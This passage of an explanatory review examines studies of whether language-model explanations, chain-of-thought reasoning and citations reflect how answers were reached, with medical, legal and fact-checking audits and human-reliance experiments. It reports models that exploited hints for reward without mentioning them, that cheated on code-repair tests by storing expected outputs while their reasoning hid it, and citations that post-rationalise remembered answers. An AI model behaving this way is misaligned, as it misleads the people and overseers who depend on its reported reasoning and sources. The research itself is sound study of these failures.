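Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations for that purpose. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions based on real data. Three of the seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. For heart disease, the test works like this:

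1. The model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same data who differs in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A separate model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first answer. It predicts what the original model will say about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
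4. The original model answers for the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions.

Taking the second patient from real data avoids medically impossible combinations, which can arise when a program edits a description. The researchers then compute the normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the plain gain is 6 points. Without them the predictor was wrong 20 percent of the time, so the normalised gain is 6/20, or 30 percent. If accuracy had started at 60 percent, the same 6 points would give a normalised gain of 15 percent. A score of 100 percent means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they lowered accuracy.

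Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain was 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The average normalised gain was highest on the diabetes data (42.8 percent) and lowest on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6.0 percent).

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models had any special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and the other four families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. The researchers see this consistent difference as evidence of self-knowledge. However, another model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictor was available to a model with no access to the first one's workings.

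Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, contrary to that principle.

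An official who read the first explanation would have expected the model to treat men and women alike. But the problem was not mainly about characteristics such as sex. In predictions of whether breast cancer would return, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead all the predictors when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy.

These results are more relevant to a hospital than most in this field, but the models read short profiles and chose between two answers, without having to find the facts they needed in a long leaflet or case file. The gain is also an average, so a doctor can't tell from it whether the explanation in front of her is one of the misleading ones.

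### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Developers may be able to train models to reason more openly, but ordinary training can hinder this. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, some models learned to exploit hints because doing so earned rewards, but mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning its written reasoning is less useful for detecting what the model is doing.

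*Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats the problem as one of routes. Information from the prompt P should reach the answer A through the chain of thought C, without a direct shortcut from P to A. The paper sets three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
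- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A tester can estimate completeness by blocking the model's attention from the answer back to the prompt and measuring how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. Another method uses gradients to compare how sensitive the answer is to the prompt and to the reasoning.

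Reasoning can meet all three requirements and still be misleading. If it ends with "so the answer is 400 mg", that sentence determines the answer and makes the prompt redundant, and editing it changes the answer, even if the paragraph before it is irrelevant. The requirements also cover only how the answer depends on the reasoning, not why the model wrote that reasoning, so the professor could still influence it without being named.

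The training methods in the paper keep the same rewards but change how the model learns from them. In one method, only the words of the reasoning contribute directly to parameter updates, which discourages shortcuts from prompt to answer. The researchers tested it on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75 percent of the time. After ordinary training, a small model followed the guess but seldom mentioned it. With the new method, the model mentioned the guess much more often and was more accurate when the guess was wrong.

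On a task about repairing computer code, models trained with either the ordinary method or the new one learned to cheat by storing the tests' expected outputs instead of fixing the code. Their reasoning almost never revealed this after ordinary training, but often did after training with the new method. In a third experiment, a model trained with the new method on mathematics without any hints later followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained one, but its reasoning was more likely to show the hint's influence.

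Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, directly reward a model for disclosing what changed its answer. They insert a word or a biased suggestion into a question and record whether the answer changes. One example asks why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" might change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model then explains its answer and is rewarded for mentioning an insertion that changed the answer or leaving out one that did not. Half of the insertions in the training data made no difference, so a model that always mentioned the insertion would be rewarded only half the time.

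They measure success by the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it. If a model mentioned 80 of 100 insertions that mattered and 20 of 100 that did not, the correlation would be 0.6. For inserted words, training raised it to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. For biased suggestions, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61. It gives the same two figures, to three decimal places, for a separate experiment in which the models only had to say whether an insertion had influenced them, so one pair may be a copying error.

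Cheah and colleagues also warn that the model's answers may have changed during training, after they had recorded which insertions mattered. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers drifting towards the old records instead of from better disclosure. The explanations also became shorter, which makes them less likely to mention something irrelevant but gives a person less to check.

A council would need the model to also report influences that nobody had trained it to report, and there is little evidence that it would. After training on inserted words alone, Llama's correlation for biased suggestions was only 0.18, and Qwen showed no transfer. Training on biased suggestions did not transfer to inserted words in either model. Before trusting a model's explanation of a refusal, the council should therefore change only the applicant's name in her file and run the case again. If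 the decision changes, the explanation should mention her name.

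## Do citations show where an answer came from?

Many systems attach citations to their answers, with or without written reasoning. A nurse who asks about a child's dose might get "200 mg every eight hours [2]", where [2] is a passage from the drug leaflet. She can check the dose against the passage without judging the model's reasoning. But she may assume that the model took the dose from that passage, which the citation doesn't guarantee.

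### Searching before or after writing

Some systems write an answer from what the model learned in training, then search for documents that support it. Others retrieve documents first and include them in the model's input when it writes the answer. These systems may write citations along with the answer or add them afterward through a second search. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that citations from a later search can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations written along with the answer might, but they aren't guaranteed to.

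In 2022, Menick and colleagues introduced GopherCite, an early example of a model trained to support its answers with verified quotes. In 2023, Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark in which a model receives numbered passages and must cite them sentence by sentence. Many later experiments use its format.

Researchers usually score citations for correctness, meaning that the cited document supports the statement. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of all statements that have a correct citation. If an answer makes four statements and cites one source for each of three, and two of those citations are correct, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2.

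Citations for trivial statements can inflate precision. Asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, one model cited several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for the answer, "three months", so a reader would have no source to check it against.

### A correct citation for a remembered answer

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

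- The system retrieved the document as context for the question.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one with a question about the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document saying that Berlin is the capital and another saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. If the model instead remembered the answer from training and then found a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer and citation look identical in both cases, so readers can't tell from them whether the citation is faithful.

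Under this definition, a citation can count as unfaithful even when it shows where a wrong answer came from. Suppose the nurse's system recommends 400 mg for a nine-year-old and cites the sentence about adults, which it did use. The citation counts as unfaithful because that sentence doesn't support the dose for a child. Jacovi and Goldberg's broader idea of faithfulness fits this case better because it doesn't require the evidence to support the answer.

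### Planting a phrase in another document

Adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues used this idea to test Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took their questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries that Wikipedia can answer.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
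2. The researchers copy a short phrase that has a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document among its passages.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites that document for the phrase.

The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the researchers had chosen the document at random. It did so in 55 percent of cases when its first answer had already cited the document for something else, and in 57 percent when it had predicted that the document was relevant but had not cited it. These percentages cover only cases in which the new answer repeated the original phrase, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time.

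Wallat and colleagues' 57 percent figure comes from tests of one model. They measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how often the model had answered from memory. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents the figure as applying to current citing systems in general, with models answering from parametric memory and finding sources afterwards.

### Four words from the model's own answer

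Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from the model's answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still available.

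They also ran the model on the same passages without the planted words, a control that the original test lacked. Subtracting the control rate shows how many citations the planting caused. In the main version of the test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the first answer had not cited for that claim. The control rate in this version is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input, and a model that always chooses its most likely next word then gives its original answer again.

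The control makes a large difference when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Because they selected passages that the model already cited, the rate when any citation of the passage counts is 100 percent without planting and 79 to 90 percent with it. When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, planting moved 10.6 to 19.7 percent of them.

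The table gives the share of claims whose citation moved in the main version. It also includes three search agents, which other researchers trained from the same Qwen model using rewards for correct final answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
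| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven, but the rate for QAMPARI was lower, at about one in eleven. Some of the moves on Natural Questions may have been fairly harmless, because for 37 percent of those questions all five passages came from the same document, so a moved citation could only point to another part of it.

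Training for correct answers did not make citations more reliable. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no statistically significant difference from the original model, in an experiment large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. R-Search did worse than the original model on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, because the rewards depended mainly on the final answer and not on the citation. However, Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages and switched off the agents' search, so the agents might cite differently in normal use.

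Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever it cites a passage because of words planted in it. But they always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model trained that way might learn to ignore stray words only at the end.

### Why one study found 57 percent and the other 14

Both studies used Natural Questions, but their results differed widely for related documents that the first answer had not cited. The missing control can't explain the difference, because its value is zero in Khan and Bhuyan's version.

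Filtering explains part of the gap. Wallat and colleagues left out cases in which the original phrase did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim. If none of the excluded cases had led to a citation of the altered document, including them would have lowered the 57 percent figure to between 36 and 40 percent, which is still well above 14 percent.

The rest probably comes from the models and how they cite. Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant, then predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with them. In the 57 percent condition, the altered documents had already passed its relevance check. It could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document without dropping the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the new citation had to replace the old one.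 With randomly chosen documents, the two studies found similar rates, 12 percent for Command R+ and 10.8 percent for Qwen on Natural Questions. This suggests that the models differ mainly in how they treat documents that already look relevant.

### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation could be a clumsy attempt to follow their instructions. They had told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and after planting, the cartoon passage contained the words "Heath Ledger plays the". They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

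A moved citation also doesn't show that the original one was unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him in the first run. The move shows only that matching words can determine what the model cites, so the model might have cited the Ledger article even if it had remembered the answer. The original citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the article.

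A citation that stays the same when a tester plants phrases in other documents doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model that remembers Bill Watts's birth date could still cite his Wikipedia article every time because that article is the best match. To find out whether the date came from memory, the tester has to change it in the article and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the fact instead of the citation

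In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether six small open models took their claims from the retrieved passages or from memory. The researchers replaced a date or other number from the answer with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A claim counted as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value, and from the passages if it gave the false one.

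The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 13.3 percent for one with 14 billion, and was 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. In one case, the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model gave the true date, 1977, and cited three of those passages. The four largest models cited passages for 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages.

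An oversight in the first version of the experiment had roughly doubled the rates. The researchers had changed dates in the text but not in the titles, so a model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they corrected this, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

The rates also depend on how implausible the false date is. For the same model, the rate was 4.6 percent when the date changed by two to five years and 16.3 percent when it changed by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date can be good judgement. In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false date with a warning that it looked wrong, which would be useful to a nurse reading a leaflet with a misprint.

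A low rate doesn't prove that the other answers originally came from the passages. For 220 of the claims, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the correct value without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. With the original passages, it had two sources for the same fact, and either could have been enough, so there may be no single source to cite. The experiment shows only which source the model follows when the two disagree.

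Abbas and colleagues used automatic checkers, which are models that judge whether one text supports another, but the scores identified claims from memory no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model that remembers an answer chooses a passage that agrees with it. That is a good explanation for ordinary passages, but it doesn't fit this test, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered values. The checkers should have detected mismatches such as 1952 versus 1977. Their failure suggests that they are also poor at judging citation correctness when a claim depends on one number.

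Methods that remove passages to see what changes also did poorly, and ContextCite performed no better than chance on the one model tested. The best signal came from comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. Even when the researchers flagged only the most suspicious claims, at most 45 percent of those claims came from memory. The signal mostly detects whether the model knows a fact, which doesn't show whether it relied on that knowledge.

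### The parts of a model that decide to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see what makes it add a citation. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which of them change the output. For the capital of Uganda, the method works roughly like this:

1. Run the model with a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. It should answer and add a citation.
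2. Run it with a similar sentence about something else. It should answer from memory without a citation.
3. Repeat one run, but replace the values in one component with those from the other run.
4. Measure how far this changes the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

When the researchers copy values from the run with the right document into the run with the wrong one, the score for a component is

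score = (patched − wrong document) ÷ (right document − wrong document)

Each term is the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. If this difference is 4 with the right document, −2 with the wrong one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, meaning that patching the component restored half of the preference for citing.

No single component controlled citation. An early layer appeared to mark "Uganda" in the document, which affected how the model represented "Uganda" in the question. Components in the middle layers then processed this information, and later ones raised the score for the bracket. Damaging one middle component removed more than 60 percent of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore most of it.

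The researchers then multiplied the output of the components that favour citation by 1.2. This restored over 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Reducing a different selection of components to 0.6 of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. Researchers can therefore make the model cite more without making it use the document more, so a citation is poor evidence that the model used the document.

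With the same adjustment, the share of HotpotQA questions for which the model cited exactly the necessary documents rose from 0.1 to 2.4 percent, which is still poor. In some failures, only the format was wrong. For example, the model wrote "from Document 1" instead of using brackets.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the document and question name the same thing, and that it can run in parallel with answering. The evidence for shallow cues is suggestive, but the wrong document was about a different subject, so the model could tell the two documents apart either by matching names or by checking for the capital. A sentence about Uganda's climate would have been a better comparison, because it would match the name without giving the capital. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not trace how the model produces its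 answer, so they can't say how much citing and answering overlap.

### Medical answers and their sources

These experiments used research models and selected passages. Audits of real products mostly test whether the cited source supports the statement. The share of citations that fail this test is still a minimum for the share that are unfaithful, because Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the source supports the statement.

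*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of seven language models using a procedure called SourceCheckup. An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), includes the instructions. A language model writes a question from a piece of medical information, and the model under test answers in two or three sentences, with web addresses as sources. Another step splits the answer into separate medical facts, and GPT-4 checks each one against the sources. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

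The 2025 study covered 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and the sources sometimes contradicted them. Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. The second figure is higher because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. If two statements each independently had a 70 percent chance of being supported, there would be a 49 percent chance that both were.

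A statement may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. If a nurse opened the source and did not find the dose there, she would at least know to look elsewhere. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation. The leaflet exists and its sentence about children supports the claim, but that sentence is not adequate for a child with kidney disease.

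In a later audit, researchers tested five public chatbots in February 2025 with ten questions in each of five areas, including cancer and vaccines, and asked for scientific references. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that about half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete. But the researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation (BMJ Future Health, 2026), so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary questions get bad answers. It also doesn't measure whether the sources support the answers.

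### Legal research tools

Legal research companies have marketed citations as a remedy for invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims on three commercial tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; peer-reviewed journal version 2025). They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so that they could not choose questions on which the tools failed. Of these, 80 concerned general legal research, 70 had answers that depended on place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption.

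The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main points. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source. It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the answer said.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
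| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval seems to have helped. Westlaw's rate may be high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and each extra statement is another chance to be wrong.

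Many of the errors came with links to real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI relied on an earlier case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it. A lawyer who only checked that *Lopez* existed and discussed the right subject would miss the problem. To catch it, she would have to read the decision, which uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

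Westlaw's tool also made statements based on overruled decisions without citing them. One answer gave a rule about the powers of certain courts with no citation. The rule's wording appeared in a Missouri decision listed in the search results below the answer, but the state's supreme court had overruled that decision on this point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes the text first and then adds citations, leaving out cases that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. They could not confirm this from outside the product. If they are right, the tool omits the very citations that would warn a lawyer that a statement relies on overruled law.

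The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024, and the companies have since changed their products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current versions. A law firm choosing a tool now could test the current version with its own questions and have a lawyer read every cited case. It should include some questions whose answers depend on overruled decisions, and check whether the tool cites the decision it relied on.

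## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

A lawyer who reads the case cited by her research tool can discover that it contradicts the tool's answer. To find out how often people catch such mistakes, researchers give them right and wrong answers, with or without explanations, and record which ones they accept. They call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. A good explanation should reduce overreliance by more than it increases underreliance, because people can avoid accepting wrong answers by rejecting everything.

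### Early results

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) reports an experiment with more than 500 participants on systems that find their own text to answer questions, as voice assistants do. Participants heard or read an explanation, which was either a retrieved paragraph, a single retrieved sentence, or a human-written summary of the evidence. Both spoken and written explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but explanations could also mislead people into accepting wrong answers.

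Results like this are hard to interpret if the system is much more accurate than the person, because an explanation can then raise the person's score just by making them trust the system and agree with it more often. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Adding explanations to the AI's answers did not improve people's decisions. It made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, even when humans had written the explanations.

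### When ChatGPT explained a wrong verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people. The workers were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Each of the others also saw one kind of help: ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages, both the passages and the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

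ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT's single explanation was right and when it was wrong.

| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

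Across all claims, people were about as accurate with explanations (74 percent) as with passages (73 percent), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were less accurate than people who saw neither, and less accurate than chance. Accepting every ChatGPT verdict would have given 78 percent accuracy, so people who read the explanations did not improve on ChatGPT's accuracy by using their own judgement.

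No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict.

People who read only the explanation had little to check it against. They most often caught a mistake (41 percent of the time) because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. People who had both the explanation and the passages mostly caught mistakes by using the passages. They caught 43 percent of mistakes, compared with 54 percent for people who had only the passages, though with 16 people in each group this difference could be chance.

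Showing people arguments for both sides reduced overreliance on ChatGPT but made them less accurate when it was right, because they had to choose between two arguments and the wrong one could be convincing. By the figures in the table, two-sided arguments produce more correct judgements than a single explanation only if the model is right less than 60 percent of the time. A hospital might prefer two-sided arguments even with a more accurate model if accepting a wrong dose is much worse than rejecting a right one.

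### Explanations compared with sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without explanations. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta was right four times and wrong four times, and its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

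| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by nearly 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. When participants got both, almost all of the reduction in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

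The benefit of sources was also small in absolute terms. Since half of Theta's answers were right, a person who accepted all of them would have scored 50 percent. Participants scored about 48 percent with explanations alone and 53 percent with sources alone.

One reason is that most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a source. Across all participants, at least one link was opened in only about a quarter of the cases that included links. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. Opening sources may not have caused the whole difference, because careful people are probably more likely to open them. Most of those who opened a source still answered wrongly, although Kim and colleagues had found the sources relevant and mostly accurate.

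People also caught more wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. The one on Brazil said yes, then said the country has 213 million of about 430 million people, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7 percent of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental, so part of the gap may exist because those three questions were easier. The high acceptance rate is more worrying than the gap, because the contradictory explanations refuted the answers they were meant to support.

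### Evidence in the same window

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. Each of the 208 participants checked eight claims with an AI system that was wrong about half of them. Two evidence documents were in the same window as the system's verdict, and participants could open each with one click. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third got only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage.

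This time, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 68 percent of their decisions and the explanation in 52 percent. In two of the three groups, they reported using the evidence clearly more often. In the group with explanations of uncertainty, the figures were 65 and 59 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations seem to have replaced some reading, since 83 percent of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent of the other two groups.

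The explanations did not noticeably increase overreliance. People used the system's wrong verdicts 39 percent of the time with explanations of the verdict, 32 percent with explanations of uncertainty and 36 percent with neither, and the differences were not statistically significant. In some earlier fact-checking studies, explanations that gave only a general summary misled people. Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations may have made flaws easier to spot by focusing on specific parts of the documents. For example, one claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation quoted a document saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less, and a participant could check the quotation in seconds.

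That is plausible, but every group could also read the documents, and that access may have prevented an increase in overreliance. The rates are also not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 68 to 83 percent, because Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. A cautious person could turn down a wrong verdict without noticing what was wrong with it. Warren and colleagues added this choice because people in pilot sessions often read the evidence and ignored the AI.

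### Labels that admit a weakness

An explanation can also warn people about an answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowdworkers pairs of answers to the same question, one of which was better supported or covered more of the topic. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with explanations. A well-supported answer came with the passages that supported it, while an unsupported one carried a notice that it had "no traceable origin".

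The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 judgements without explanations and 165 of 300 with them. The improvement is large, but the notices came close to telling people which answer was worse, and 45 percent of the judgements still didn't favour the better one. Many workers preferred a weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Six workers made 60 percent of the judgements, so the result depends heavily on a few people. The experiment also didn't test whether people could find a mistake in an answer, only which answer they trusted.

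### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, which fits most of these results. If an explanation doesn't make checking much easier, people have little reason to use it to check the answer. This can happen in reading comprehension, where reading an explanation may take about as much effort as reading a short passage.

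To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In the first of five studies, with 340 participants, some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting had no clear effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes, where people could find the exit themselves fairly easily, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares.

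Later studies varied how hard it was to check an answer. When the explanation was a list of directions through a maze, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong answers than they did with a highlighted path, and at least as many as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people took part in that version. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

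The account explains why links helped Kim and colleagues' participants so little, since they had to leave the page and search a website, and why Warren and colleagues' participants read so much more. It also suggests that a reading system's explanations could be most useful for long documents. Pointing to the page with the stray address in a 200-page housing file could save an official an hour, whereas pointing to one sentence in a three-sentence leaflet saves the nurse almost no time.

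However, a wrong answer can be harder to spot in a document than in a maze. Anyone can see when a path crosses a wall, and such a path is certainly wrong. The leaflet's sentence about children looks right even when the child has kidney disease, and highlighting it may discourage the nurse from looking for the exception.

As systems improve, the same amount of checking also catches fewer mistakes. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read passages instead of an explanation spent about 1.5 minutes more on each claim and were right 19 percentage points more often when ChatGPT was wrong. If a system were wrong only 2 percent of the time and those figures still held, reading passages would catch about one more mistake in every 260 claims and take more than six extra hours. Few busy people would keep that up, so it makes sense to save careful checking for the answers that could do the most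 harm.

### Doctors and their trust in the system

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested doctors as well as laypeople. The 20 doctors in each group chose one of four diagnoses for each of 30 invented patients. They decided alone, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence, and decided again. Then they learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Without help, they were right 74 percent of the time, about as often as the AI.

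Doctors relied too much on the AI despite their expertise. When it gave a wrong diagnosis that differed from their first one, they switched to the AI's diagnosis 26 percent of the time if their trust in it was high and 8 percent if their trust was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason varied the AI's explanations according to how much the user trusted it. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. In tests with doctors making diagnoses and laypeople answering science questions, giving the opposing reasons at high trust reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent. Supporting reasons helped at low trust, but doctors who saw them in every case made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw them.

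These reasons may have helped partly by slowing people down, since a ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance among laypeople with high trust. The method would be hard to use on a ward because doctors would have to report their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough. Doctors also rarely learn the correct diagnosis within seconds, so their trust would have less chance to adjust to the AI's real accuracy.

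### From the experiment to the ward

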